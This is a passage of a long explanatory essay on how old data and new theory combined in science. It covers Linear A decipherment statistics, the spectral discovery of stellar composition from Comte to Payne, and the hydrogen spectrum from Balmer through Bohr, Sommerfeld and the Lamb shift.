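Chance matches are a larger problem. Most Semitic roots have three consonants. If the script distinguishes 12 consonants, there are 12³ = 1,728 combinations. If a Semitic dictionary has 1,500 roots scattered among them at random, a meaningless string of three syllables would match at least one root 58 per cent of the time. Matches would be more frequent if the reader could also try a second Semitic language or add consonants that the script leaves out. A list of 408 translations is weak evidence unless wrong sound values would produce a much shorter list.

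AI Clambake reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim, and Mint's *Cracking the code*, a later commentary, describes it as still under review. Specialists can most easily check the sounds Di Mino proposes for five Linear B signs whose values were unknown, because the right sounds should produce recognisable Greek words. He could also settle on all his sound values now and apply them to the Knossos ring when its excavators publish it in full. This would be similar to the test Ventris passed with the tripod tablet, because the ring also has pictures.

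### What would help

More Linear A text would help researchers find inflections and build a grid for the signs that Linear B lacks, but new text appears slowly. According to CNR, texts found since 1985 and made public by 2023 added only 427 signs to the corpus, or about 11 a year. At that rate, the corpus would take almost 700 years to double. Finding one large archive could change this, as Blegen's discovery at Pylos did for Linear B.

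A bilingual text, with the same passage in Linear A and a known language, would help scholars decipher Linear A more than a much larger number of tablets in Linear A alone. They could use the known language as a reference, as astronomers use the spectra of known elements to interpret starlight. Scholars used the Rosetta Stone this way to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. Such a text may exist for Linear A, because the Minoans traded with Egypt and the Levant, where scribes used scripts that scholars can now read.

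A known related language could also provide meanings, as later Greek did for Linear B. The most obvious candidate is Eteocretan, which people in eastern Crete wrote in the Greek alphabet about a thousand years after the Minoans. Scholars can pronounce its few surviving inscriptions but cannot understand them either.

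## The chemical composition of the stars

Astronomers find out which elements a star contains by studying its spectrum, the band of colours that its light forms after passing through a prism. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte argued that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within 25 years, physicists identified sodium in the Sun from a dark line in sunlight that had been recorded before Comte wrote.

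### What Comte claimed

In the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive*, Comte wrote that astronomers could determine the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the heavenly bodies, but could never by any means study their chemical composition. His term "heavenly bodies" covered the Sun and planets as well as the stars.

Comte saw no way to work out the chemistry of the stars, because we can only see them and cannot experiment on them. He believed that sight gives astronomers only angles and times to measure, which are enough for geometry and mechanics but not, in his view, for chemistry.

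Comte applied the same reasoning to the atmospheres of planets. Some writers had inferred that the air on Venus is as dense as the Earth's because both bend light at the horizon by about half a degree. He objected that the amount of bending depends on which gases are present as well as on their density. This was a good argument, since one measurement cannot determine two unknowns. He also held that the true average temperatures of the stars would stay unknown, because they depend on conditions inside the stars.

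Comte admitted that it was rash to set the limits of knowledge too precisely. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances to some stars soon, and Bessel did so three years later.

### The lines in sunlight

The English chemist William Wollaston saw dark lines crossing the Sun's spectrum in 1802, and the Bavarian optician Joseph von Fraunhofer later found them independently. According to *A Century of Spectrum Analysis*, Fraunhofer first noticed two bright yellow lines close together in the light of a tallow candle, then looked for the same pair in sunlight and found dark lines instead. By 1814 he had mapped hundreds of them and labelled the most prominent with letters. The dark pair he called D was at exactly the same place in the spectrum as the candle's bright yellow pair.

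Fraunhofer also found that the Moon and planets, which reflect sunlight, have the same lines as the Sun, while the stars have lines in different places. If the Earth's air had caused all the lines, every star would have shown the same ones. Most of the lines therefore had to come from the Sun and stars themselves.

The records available in 1835 gave the positions of the spectral lines, but no amount of studying them could have shown which element produced which line. To find that out, someone had to measure the light from known elements.

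### Why the lines are dark

The electrons in an atom can have only certain energies. When an electron drops from a higher energy to a lower one, the atom emits light of one particular wavelength. The atom can also absorb light of that wavelength, which raises the electron back to the higher energy. Each element has its own set of energies and so its own set of spectral lines.

In 1859 the physicist Gustav Kirchhoff sent sunlight through a flame containing table salt (sodium chloride). He expected the flame's bright yellow lines to fill in the dark D lines. They did when the sunlight was weak, but when it was strong the D lines became darker. He then replaced the sunlight with limelight, the glow of very hot lime, which has no dark lines. After passing through a cooler flame containing salt, the limelight had dark lines at D.

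Kirchhoff explained the result with a law about heat and light. If a gas absorbs a fraction *a* of the light at some wavelength, it also emits that fraction of what a perfect emitter at the same temperature would give off. Let S be the brightness of the source behind the gas and G the brightness of a perfect emitter at the temperature of the gas. The brightness at the line is then:

(1 − a)S + aG

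Just beside the line, the gas has no effect and the brightness is S. The line is therefore dark if S is greater than G, which happens when the source is hotter than the gas. For example, if S is 10, G is 2 and *a* is one half, the line has a brightness of 6 against a background of 10. Without the source, the same gas has a brightness of 1 against a background of 0, so the line is bright.

The Sun's D lines are dark because sodium vapour in its atmosphere lies in front of hotter material.

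### Matching the lines to elements

Kirchhoff and the chemist Robert Bunsen then set out to find which lines belong to which metals. In *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra* (1860), they describe melting a bead of each salt onto a platinum wire and holding it in the flame of Bunsen's gas burner, which gives little light of its own. When they repeated the tests with different compounds of each metal and with several kinds of flame, from burning sulphur to hydrogen, each metal's lines stayed in the same places.

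Kirchhoff and Bunsen varied the compound and the flame in their experiments and found that each metal's spectral lines stayed in the same place. Without this result, the method would not have worked for the Sun, because nobody knew which compounds the Sun contained or how hot its atmosphere was. Kirchhoff and Bunsen also found two blue lines that belonged to no known metal and announced a new element, later named caesium.

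To compare an element's spectrum with the Sun's, Kirchhoff let sunlight into one half of a slit and the light of a flame or electric spark into the other, so that the two spectra appeared one above the other. He found that about sixty bright lines of iron matched dark lines in the Sun's spectrum. He considered whether this could be chance. The solar lines are so crowded that a bright line might have an even chance of seeming to match one, but sixty lines would all match by chance only once in 2⁶⁰ attempts, or about 10¹⁸.

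Other elements were harder to identify. In the second part of his *Researches on the Solar Spectrum* (1863), Kirchhoff confirmed barium, copper and zinc, but he found too few matches to be sure of strontium or cadmium. Many cobalt lines had solar counterparts, but others just as bright had none. He also withdrew the claim, made with Bunsen in 1860, that a red line of potassium matched the Sun's A line. A more powerful instrument showed that the potassium line was double and that neither half lay at A.

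Some lines came from the Earth's atmosphere rather than the Sun. Kirchhoff's pupil Karl Hofmann saw many dark lines grow stronger late in the afternoon, when sunlight passes through more of the Earth's air, so these lines came at least partly from the atmosphere. Oxygen in the atmosphere also produces the A line.

### Foucault's observation in 1849

The French physicist Léon Foucault had seen dark D lines appear in the same way ten years before Kirchhoff. George Stokes, a physicist at Cambridge, translated Foucault's report in an 1860 letter that appears in *Extracts relating to the Early History of Spectrum Analysis* (1904). Foucault was studying an electric arc between two pieces of charcoal, and its spectrum had a bright double line that looked like the Sun's D line. He had no instrument for measuring the angles, so he compared the two lines by sending sunlight through the arc, and the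 Sun's dark line grew darker. When he replaced the sunlight with light from a glowing charcoal tip, which has no lines of its own, a dark line appeared at D.

Foucault did not conclude that the Sun contains sodium. Stokes came closer when he suggested in conversation that molecules emitting light of a certain wavelength also absorb it, which pointed to sodium in the Sun's atmosphere. Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, believed that spectrum analysis would have arrived ten years earlier if someone had followed up this idea at the time.

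That is plausible, but there was also a factual obstacle. The yellow lines appeared in almost every flame, including flames that seemed to contain no sodium. In February 1854 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wrote to Stokes to ask whether any substance other than soda was connected with D, and whether the bright lines ever appeared without soda. Their letters are printed in *Correspondence of Prof. G. G. Stokes and Prof. W. Thomson*.

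The yellow sodium line had looked like a property of flames in general because traces of salt in ordinary air are enough to produce it. Kirchhoff and Bunsen showed this by exploding 3 milligrams of sodium chlorate in the far corner of a room of 60 cubic metres while watching a colourless flame through a prism. Within minutes the flame turned yellow, and the sodium line lasted for ten minutes. By their figures, no more than about 3 billionths of a gram of the salt was passing through the flame each second. (They printed a total ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

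Someone who took Stokes's idea seriously in 1849 would still have had to carry out tests like these. Foucault's observation was an important clue that physicists were slow to use, but it came from a laboratory.

### Stars, nebulae and helium

In 1862 and 1863, the English astronomer William Huggins and the chemist William Allen Miller compared starlight with the light of known elements. Kirchhoff's published maps covered only part of the spectrum, so Huggins made his own and described them in *On the Spectra of Some of the Chemical Elements* (1863).

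Huggins later explained their method in a paper reprinted in Henry Roscoe's *Spectrum Analysis*. They accepted that a star contained an element only if several lines agreed in both position and general character. They also knew that a star's motion towards or away from the Earth would shift all its lines. Their instrument would have revealed a shift as large as the gap between the two D lines, which requires a speed of about 300 kilometres a second, but they saw none. They found sodium, magnesium and iron in the bright star Aldebaran.

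Huggins also examined nebulae, the faint clouds of light that some astronomers thought were distant groups of stars. He could determine the spectra of 70 of them, and about a third had bright lines, which meant that they were glowing gas.

Some spectral lines had no match in any laboratory. During a solar eclipse in August 1868, observers saw a bright yellow line in the gas at the Sun's edge, and several took it for sodium. The English astronomer Norman Lockyer measured its position that autumn and found it close to sodium's D lines but separate from them. He attributed it to a new element, helium. Fraunhofer's map would not have revealed helium, which leaves almost no trace in ordinary sunlight. In 1895 William Ramsay treated a uranium mineral with acid, hoping to obtain argon, and collected a gas with the same yellow line.

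For 27 years, then, a new element could explain the line, but so could a familiar one under unusual conditions, as Mendeleev thought. He was wrong about helium, but a similar explanation was right for a green line in the nebulae. Huggins had matched that line with nitrogen. Better measurements ruled this out, and astronomers proposed another new element, "nebulium". In 1927 the American physicist Ira Bowen showed that the line comes from oxygen atoms that have lost two electrons, in gas much thinner than laboratories could then produce.

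### How much hydrogen

Matching the lines shows which elements are present, but not how much of each. Iron and calcium have many strong lines in the Sun's spectrum, and most astronomers in the early 1920s assumed that the Sun's composition resembled that of the Earth's crust. This assumption had some support, because Arthur Eddington's mathematical model of stars used a similar composition and correctly reproduced the relation between a star's mass and its brightness.

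A line's strength also depends on how many atoms are in the right state to absorb it. The Indian physicist Meghnad Saha worked out in 1920 how heat ionises a gas, or strips electrons from its atoms:

n₁ / n₀ = C T^(3/2) e^(−χ/kT) / nₑ

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of neutral and ionised atoms in a given volume, nₑ is the number of free electrons, T is the temperature, χ is the energy needed to remove an electron, k is a constant of nature and C is a constant that depends on the element. A similar exponential gives the share of atoms in which an electron has moved to a higher energy without escaping.

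Hydrogen's visible lines need atoms of that second kind, with 10.2 electronvolts of extra energy (an electronvolt is a unit suited to single atoms). At 5,800 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, kT is 0.50 electronvolts. The higher energy also has four times as many available states as the lowest, so the fraction of hydrogen atoms that can absorb these lines is:

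4 × e^(−10.2/0.50) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹

At the Sun's surface, only about one hydrogen atom in 180 million has the extra energy it needs to absorb hydrogen's visible lines. Most of the calcium there has lost one electron and can absorb calcium's two strongest lines without extra energy. Even with about 500,000 hydrogen atoms for every calcium atom, roughly the modern figure, the calcium atoms ready to absorb outnumber the hydrogen atoms ready to absorb by more than 300 to 1.

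Cecilia Payne, a graduate student at Harvard, used this kind of reasoning on spectra that the observatory had collected over 40 years. For each line, she looked for the type of star in which it only just becomes visible. She assumed that at this point every element has about the same number of atoms ready to absorb, and used the theory to calculate what fraction of the element's atoms these were. If the fraction is one in a thousand for one element and one in a million for another, the second must be a thousand times as abundant. In her 1925 thesis, she calculated that hydrogen was about a million times as abundant as metals such as aluminium, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Century Ago, Pioneering Astrophysicist Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin Showed Us What Stars Are*. Helium was abundant too.

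Few people had both the theory and the data. DeVorkin (2010), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, recounts that Saha knew the spectra he needed were in Massachusetts and California, and tried and failed to get support for a visit to the Mount Wilson observatory. Edward Milne and Ralph Fowler gave his equation a stronger theoretical basis and assigned Payne, then their student in England, to test it against observations of stars. At Harvard, Donald Menzel was working on the same questions for Henry Norris Russell, the influential Princeton astronomer who reviewed Payne's thesis.

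Russell told Payne in January 1925 that so much hydrogen was "clearly impossible". He argued that spectral lines needing a lot of energy seemed stronger than the simple theory implied, and that nobody yet knew how readily atoms in each state absorb light. Payne published her figures but wrote that the abundances of hydrogen and helium were "almost certainly not real".

Many accounts treat this as an injustice to a young woman. DeVorkin does not deny that Payne faced discrimination, but he points out that Russell gave similar advice to others. In 1926, Russell recommended adding "judicial weasel words" to another Harvard student's paper. Payne's numbers also had a weakness, since they put helium ahead of hydrogen, the reverse of the modern order.

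Svein Rosseland suggested a rival explanation, that hydrogen had been driven out of a star's interior and collected in its outer layers, which are the only part that produces the spectrum. Russell mentioned this idea in his 1927 textbook, where he was still puzzled by the strength of the hydrogen lines. In 1929 he accepted the result, arguing from the physics of the hydrogen atom, and called Payne's thesis the most important earlier determination of its kind. According to Cosmos' *This week in science history*, he wrote that the great abundance of hydrogen "can hardly be doubted". In 1932 Eddington and Bengt Strömgren separately calculated that the interiors of stars also contain a large share of hydrogen. The American Museum of Natural History's *Cecilia Payne and the Composition of the Stars* gives the current figure for everything heavier than hydrogen and helium as less than 2 per cent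 of a star's mass.

### Comte's rule

Comte had a sensible rule for deciding which questions about the stars people could answer. He considered a question open if it ultimately depended on visual observation and closed if it clearly needed some other kind of contact, and he recommended suspending judgement in doubtful cases. Spectra are visual observations, so by his own rule the question of composition was open. He mistakenly assumed that people could learn only angles and times by looking at the stars.

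Comte was right that nobody could experiment on a star. Kirchhoff and Bunsen experimented on salts instead, and Payne needed twentieth-century atomic theory to turn the strengths of spectral lines into quantities of each element. Comte's claim about temperature has held up a little better. Payne's work gave the temperatures of stars' atmospheres, but astronomers still have to calculate the temperature deep inside a star from a model, because the star's light comes only from its outer layers.

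## The hydrogen spectrum from Balmer to quantum mechanics

Kirchhoff and Bunsen used spectral lines to identify elements without knowing why each element's lines lie where they do. Physicists first explained the lines of hydrogen, the lightest element. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss mathematician, found a formula for their wavelengths, and in 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr explained the formula with a model of the atom. Physicists gave up Bohr's model in 1925, although it gave the right wavelengths.

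### Balmer's formula

The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured hydrogen's four visible lines very accurately. Other researchers had looked for simple harmonic ratios between an element's lines, like those between musical notes. MacTutor credits Arthur Schuster with showing in 1881 that this approach was inadequate.

Balmer found that Ångström's four wavelengths are 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 3645.6 ångströms. If the second and fourth fractions are rewritten as 16/12 and 36/32, the numerators are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. The wavelength λ is therefore:

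λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

The formula gives 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08 ångströms for the red line, where n is 3, and 3645.6 × 36/32 = 4101.3 ångströms for the violet line, where n is 6.

Balmer had fitted the formula to these four lines. With n = 7 it gave a fifth line, at 3969.65 ångströms, which he did not know of. He thought that either hydrogen did not emit this line under ordinary conditions or the formula was not general. His colleague Eduard Hagenbach then told him that H. W. Vogel and William Huggins had already measured more hydrogen lines, in the violet and ultraviolet.

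| n | Formula | Measured | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | Ångström |
| 4 | 4860.8 | 4860.74 | Ångström |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | Ångström |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | Ångström |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | Vogel |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | Vogel |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | Vogel |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | Vogel |
| 11 | 3770.2 | 3769 | Vogel |

The last five lines were already on record, but by Balmer's account he had not used them, which makes them a novel prediction. If we assume, for this calculation only, that Vogel's five lines were equally likely to fall anywhere between 3,700 and 4,000 ångströms, the chance that they would lie within 3 ångströms of five different predicted wavelengths is about one in 2.6 million.

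### Rydberg's form and Ritz's principle

In 1888 the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg put the formula in a more general form:

1/λ = R (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Here n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers, with n₂ larger than n₁, and R is now called the Rydberg constant. Balmer's lines have n₁ = 2, and his number gives R = 4/3645.6 per ångström, or about 10,972,000 per metre. The modern value for hydrogen is about 10,968,000.

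The new form also corrected Balmer's treatment of other series of lines. He had considered series in which 9 or 16 replaces the 4 in his formula, but he kept 3645.6 as the multiplier for all of them, which would put the first line of the n₁ = 3 series at 8,333 ångströms. Rydberg's form puts it at about 18,750 ångströms, far into the infrared, where Friedrich Paschen observed the series in 1908.

In the same year the Swiss physicist Walther Ritz stated a rule that applies to other elements too. Each element has a list of numbers, called terms, and the frequency of every line is the difference between two of them. (The frequency of light is its speed divided by its wavelength.) Adding or subtracting the frequencies of two lines can therefore give the frequency of a third. For example, the frequency of hydrogen's red line is the difference between terms 2 and 3, and the frequency of its blue-green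 line is the difference between terms 2 and 4. Subtracting the first frequency from the second gives the difference between terms 3 and 4. With Ångström's wavelengths, this gives a line at 18,748 ångströms, the first line of Paschen's series. Ångström's measurements were already enough to calculate this line's position, but nobody had a reason to do the subtraction without Ritz's rule.

### Twenty-eight years

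Balmer's formula went unexplained for 28 years. Physicists expected an atom to emit light at the frequencies at which its parts vibrate or revolve. An electric charge moving round an ellipse should therefore emit light at its frequency of revolution and at whole multiples of it, like the overtones of a violin string. Hydrogen's frequencies instead crowd together towards a limit.

Three discoveries made Bohr's explanation possible, and all of them came from laboratory measurements of other things.

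In 1897, J. J. Thomson in Cambridge studied the rays that cross a nearly empty glass tube when a high voltage is applied. A magnet bent the rays, and he concluded that they were negatively charged particles, now called electrons, with less than a thousandth of the mass of a hydrogen atom. Later experiments measured the electron's charge, e, and its mass, m.

**Planck's constant, 1900.** Max Planck in Berlin was trying to explain how much light a hot body gives off at each frequency. Older physics gave every possible vibration of the light an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. There is no limit to how high the frequencies can go, so the total energy would be infinite. Planck found that the measurements fit if the average energy at frequency ν is:

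hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

(Here e is the number 2.718, not the electron's charge.) At low frequencies this expression is close to kT, and at high frequencies it falls almost to zero. Planck derived it by assuming that the vibrating charges in the hot body can have only energies that are whole multiples of hν. He found h, now called Planck's constant, by fitting the formula to the measured light.

**The nucleus, 1911.** Thomson pictured the atom as a sphere of positive charge with electrons inside it. In Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Manchester, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles (heavy, positively charged particles from radioactive elements) at thin sheets of metal, and a few bounced back. Baily (2012), in *Early Atomic Models*, explains that Rutherford could account for these large deflections by single encounters with a small, massive centre, but not by many encounters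 with Thomson's spheres.

The hydrogen lines could not have supplied any of this. They determine a single number, R, which in Bohr's theory is proportional to me⁴/h³, so doubling e and dividing m by 16 would leave every line where it is. The lines also don't show where an atom's positive charge is. They did provide the list of terms, a large part of what Bohr needed, but nobody could interpret the terms as energies before Planck had connected energy with frequency.

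Other physicists had most of the same material as Bohr. In 1910 Arthur Haas used Thomson's model of the atom and Planck's constant to relate the size of a hydrogen atom to the electron's charge and mass. In 1912 J. W. Nicholson proposed that the angular momentum of an atom's electrons (for one electron in a circle, its mass times its speed times the radius) changes only in fixed steps. His calculations matched spectral lines from the Sun's outer atmosphere very accurately, but he attributed the lines to an element that does not exist. Both men assumed that the light an atom emits has the same frequency as the electron's motion, and neither derived Balmer's formula.

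In January 1913 Bohr told Rutherford that his work did not deal with spectra. He later recalled that he looked up the spectral formulas after a colleague named Hansen asked how his theory fitted them. By March he had drafted a complete derivation of Balmer's formula. Most of the 28 years between the formula and its derivation therefore passed before the necessary measurements existed. Once Bohr combined those measurements with the formula, he finished the derivation within weeks.

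### Bohr's derivation

An electron circling a nucleus should continually emit light, lose energy and spiral inwards. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, simply assumed that in certain orbits it does not. It emits light only when it jumps from one of these orbits to a smaller one, and the energy it loses equals hν. The allowed orbits are those in which the angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π. The rest is algebra, here in the electrical units Bohr used:

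1. The nucleus attracts the electron with a force e²/r², which keeps it in a circle of radius r at speed v. This requires mv²/r = e²/r², so mv² = e²/r.
2. The rule for angular momentum is mvr = nh/2π, where n is a whole number.
3. Squaring the second equation and using the first gives r = n²h²/(4π²me²). For n = 1 the orbit is about 1.1 ångströms across, roughly the size of an atom.
4. The energy needed to pull the electron free is e²/2r, or 2π²me⁴/(n²h²).
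5. A jump from orbit n₂ to orbit n₁ releases the difference between two such energies. Dividing by h gives the frequency:

ν = (2π²me⁴/h³) (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

This is Rydberg's formula, and the first factor should equal R times the speed of light, c. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second from the values then available for e, m and h, while the spectrum gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵. The difference of 6 per cent was within the errors of the constants, because a 1 per cent error in e changes the result by 5 per cent when m comes from the measured ratio e/m. With modern values, the calculation gives 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

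Bohr also derived the factor in another way, starting from the spectrum. If light comes in amounts hν, Rydberg's formula implies that the electron's energies are hcR/n². For large n, a jump to the next orbit then gives light of frequency 2cR/n³. Ordinary mechanics gives the frequency at which an electron with this energy goes round:

√2 (hcR)^(3/2) / (π e² √m n³)

Older physics worked well for slow vibrations, so Bohr required the two frequencies to agree when n is large. The n³ cancels, and solving for cR gives 2π²me⁴/h³ again. In this version, Bohr takes the pattern of the energies from the spectral record and their scale from the laboratory constants, and he no longer needs the rule about angular momentum.

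Spectroscopists later found more series of hydrogen lines. Theodore Lyman reported two ultraviolet lines with n₁ = 1 in 1914, Frederick Brackett found infrared lines with n₁ = 4 in 1922, and August Pfund found infrared lines with n₁ = 5 in 1924. These discoveries did little to favour Bohr's theory over Rydberg's unexplained formula, since both gave the same wavelengths.

### The helium lines

In 1896 the American astronomer Edward Pickering found a series of lines in the star ζ Puppis that fit Balmer's formula if n can also be a half-integer, such as 2½ or 3½. Astronomers attributed them to hydrogen in an unusual state. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced several of the lines in London from a mixture of hydrogen and helium, but not from pure hydrogen.

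Bohr attributed the lines to helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons. The nucleus has a charge of 2e, so the attraction on the remaining electron is twice as strong, and all the frequencies are four times as high:

ν = 4cR (1/4² − 1/n₂²) = cR (1/2² − 1/(n₂/2)²)

The half-integers appear whenever n₂ is odd. Evan Evans, at Manchester, soon produced the lines from helium without hydrogen.

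Fowler then objected that the measured ratio between the helium and hydrogen constants was 4.0016 instead of 4. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact, the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, which has the same effect as replacing m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and the helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes:

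4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) = 4.00163

Fowler conceded. The correction is only 2 ångströms for the helium line nearest hydrogen's blue-green line, but Bohr had no number he could adjust to produce it. When Albert Einstein heard of the helium result, he called it "an enormous achievement" and thought the theory must be right.

The ratio is excellent evidence that the lines come from helium atoms with one electron. It is weaker evidence for Bohr's orbits, because any theory in which the energies are proportional to the electron's mass needs the same correction. Bohr also attributed three other astronomical lines to lithium atoms with one electron. His formula's match to those lines was much less impressive, because he could choose the four whole numbers that produced it.

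### Where Bohr's atom failed

A neutral helium atom has one more electron than the ion that Bohr had explained well. He placed the two electrons at opposite ends of a circle's diameter. Each repels the other with a quarter of the force that a charge e at the centre would exert, so each electron in effect orbits a charge of 1.75e. Removing the electron from hydrogen takes 13.6 electronvolts, so removing both from helium should take 2 × 1.75² × 13.6 = 83.3 electronvolts. Removing the second takes 4 × 13.6 = 54.4 of this, which leaves 28.9 for the first, compared with a measured value of 24.6.

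An error of 17 per cent was large for a theory that gave hydrogen's lines so precisely. Many physicists tried other arrangements of the orbits, and in 1923 Max Born and Werner Heisenberg concluded that a consistent calculation for helium "leads to wrong values for the energy terms", as *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) quotes them. The theory also failed for molecules. *Rise and fall of the old quantum theory* (2008) describes how Wolfgang Pauli could not find a stable state for two hydrogen nuclei sharing one electron, although such a molecule exists.

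Bohr's theory also had no proper way to calculate how bright each line is. He estimated the brightness by comparison with classical physics, a method that is reliable only for large orbits.

### The same levels from different principles

In 1925 Heisenberg gave up orbits, which nobody could observe, and built a theory on the frequencies and brightnesses of the lines. Each line involves two states, so he arranged the quantities in tables with one row and one column for each state. Ritz's principle told him how to multiply the tables. If ν(i, j) is the frequency for a jump between states i and j, then:

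ν(i, j) + ν(j, k) = ν(i, k)

A vibration at the first frequency multiplied by one at the second therefore gives a vibration at the third, which is also in the table. To find the entry for i to k in the product of two tables, Heisenberg multiplied the entry for i to j in the first table by the entry for j to k in the second, and added the results for every j. Born recognised this as matrix multiplication, which mathematicians already knew. The entries also determine how bright the lines are.

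Pauli soon applied the new theory to hydrogen. Under an inverse-square force, the long axis of an elliptical orbit keeps its direction, a fact Newton had used to test his law of gravitation. Pauli wrote down matrices for this fixed direction and for the angular momentum. The rules for multiplying them allowed only the energies that Bohr had found.

In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger obtained the same energies from an equation for waves. For a wave ψ that depends only on the distance r from the nucleus, and an energy E, the equation is:

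−(h²/8π²m)(ψ″ + 2ψ′/r) − (e²/r)ψ = Eψ

The primes stand for the first and second rates of change with distance. The simplest solution is a wave that fades outwards as ψ = e^(−r/a), where the first e is again 2.718. Substituting it gives:

−(h²/8π²m)(1/a² − 2/(ar)) − e²/r = E

E cannot depend on r, so the two terms with 1/r must cancel. This requires a = h²/(4π²me²), the radius of Bohr's smallest orbit, and leaves E = −2π²me⁴/h², Bohr's energy for n = 1. The minus sign means the electron is bound. Other waves that fade at large distances give the rest of his energies.

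Schrödinger soon showed that his theory and Heisenberg's were mathematically equivalent. Both contradict Bohr's theory on other points. In the lowest state, Bohr's electron circles with an angular momentum of h/2π, while in the new theory it has no orbital angular momentum. Physicists could not use Balmer's lines to decide between the old theory and the new one, because the lines' frequencies depend only on the energies, which are the same in both. Helium provided a better test, and in 1926 Heisenberg used the new theory to explain why helium has two separate sets of lines.

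### Sommerfeld's coincidence

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had found in 1887 that some of hydrogen's lines are really groups of lines very close together, known as fine structure. Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich explained it in 1916 by extending Bohr's model. He allowed elliptical orbits, labelled by a second whole number, k, and took account of special relativity, in which the electron's mass increases with its speed. The energy needed to free the electron is then very nearly:

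(hcR/n²) [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)]

Here α is 2πe²/hc, or about 1/137. For n = 2 the last bracket is 5/4 when k is 1 and 1/4 when k is 2, so there are two energies instead of one. The difference splits the red line by about 0.16 ångströms, or one part in 40,000 of its wavelength. This is about as large as the largest discrepancy between Balmer's formula and Ångström's measurements. Paschen soon confirmed Sommerfeld's predictions for ionised helium, where the energy differences are 16 times as large.

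In 1928 Paul Dirac published an equation that combined relativity with quantum mechanics, and it gave exactly Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen's energies. Yet Dirac's equation has no elliptical orbits, and it includes spin, a built-in angular momentum of the electron that was unknown when Sommerfeld derived his formula.

Most physicists have regarded the agreement as luck. Heisenberg called it a miracle and Schrödinger an accident, according to Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*. Sommerfeld had left out both the electron's wave nature and its spin, and the two errors cancelled. Treating the electron as a wave without spin replaces k with k − ½. Schrödinger had tried such a relativistic equation, and *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) notes that it makes the total splitting for n = 2 too large by a factor of 8/3. Including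 spin shifts k − ½ by another half, up or down, which makes it a whole number again.

The case challenges scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is a sign that it is at least approximately true. Vickers (2010), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, argued that realists almost certainly could not explain Sommerfeld's success by saying his theory was approximately true. He later gave a partial answer in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, which attributes the success to mathematical structure that Sommerfeld's theory shares with Dirac's. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) compares this case with an earlier theory of how metals conduct heat and electricity, where a shared structure is much harder to find. That theory gave nearly the right ratio between the two conductivities because it made one quantity about 100 times too large and another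 about 100 times too small.

Vickers's answer is plausible for Sommerfeld's formula, but it does not justify the electron orbits in his model. Sommerfeld's theory and Dirac's predict the same energies for hydrogen, so measurements of those energies, however accurate, give a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. The evidence against Sommerfeld's model came from the brightness of the lines, from helium and from the way magnetic fields split lines.

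### The Lamb shift

The formula that Sommerfeld and Dirac shared was also slightly wrong, because it gives the same energy to two of hydrogen's n = 2 states, 2S½ and 2P½. In the 1930s some measurements of the red line did not quite fit the formula. Simon Pasternack suggested in 1938 that the two states differ in energy by the equivalent of about 900 megahertz (million vibrations per second), but most physicists blamed impurities in the hydrogen, according to Gold (2025) in *Lamb shift*.

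The optical data were hard to interpret because the atoms in a gas move in all directions, which slightly shifts the frequency of the light from each one. At room temperature this smears the red line over about 5,700 megahertz, more than six times the difference Pasternack proposed. The smearing is proportional to frequency, so it is far smaller for microwaves, whose frequencies are more than 10,000 times lower.

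Willis Lamb had worked on radar at Columbia University during the Second World War. In 1947 he and Robert Retherford used microwaves to measure the difference between the states directly, in an experiment that they later described in *Fine Structure of the Hydrogen Atom. Part I* (1950):

1. They bombarded hydrogen atoms with electrons to put some of them into the 2S½ state, which lasts unusually long.
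2. These atoms flew to a metal plate and knocked electrons out of it, which produced a measurable current.
3. On the way, the atoms passed through microwaves. At the right frequency, the microwaves moved them into a 2P state, from which they dropped almost at once to the lowest state.
4. Atoms in the lowest state could not knock electrons out of the plate, so the current fell.

The frequencies at which the current fell showed that 2S½ lies about 1,000 megahertz above 2P½ (the modern figure is 1,058). Within weeks Hans Bethe calculated a difference of about 1,040 megahertz by including the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field. His method was approximate, and physicists developed quantum electrodynamics, the full quantum theory of light and electrons, partly to do such calculations properly. In 1972 a group at Stanford University used lasers to avoid most of the smearing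 and saw the Lamb shift directly in hydrogen's red line, according to Physics Today's *Fine‐structure components of Hα line resolved* (1972).

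## The cosmic microwave background and other signals found in old data

The cosmic microwave background is faint microwave radiation that reaches the Earth almost equally from every direction. It has the spectrum of an object at 2.725 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero), and cosmologists regard it as heat left over from the early universe. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, of Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, published its discovery in 1965. Several other researchers had already measured its effects without recognising it. Ratra and Vogeley (2007), in *The Beginning and Evolution of the Universe*, do not find this surprising, because the radiation produces about 1 per cent of the "snow" between channels on a television with an ordinary aerial.

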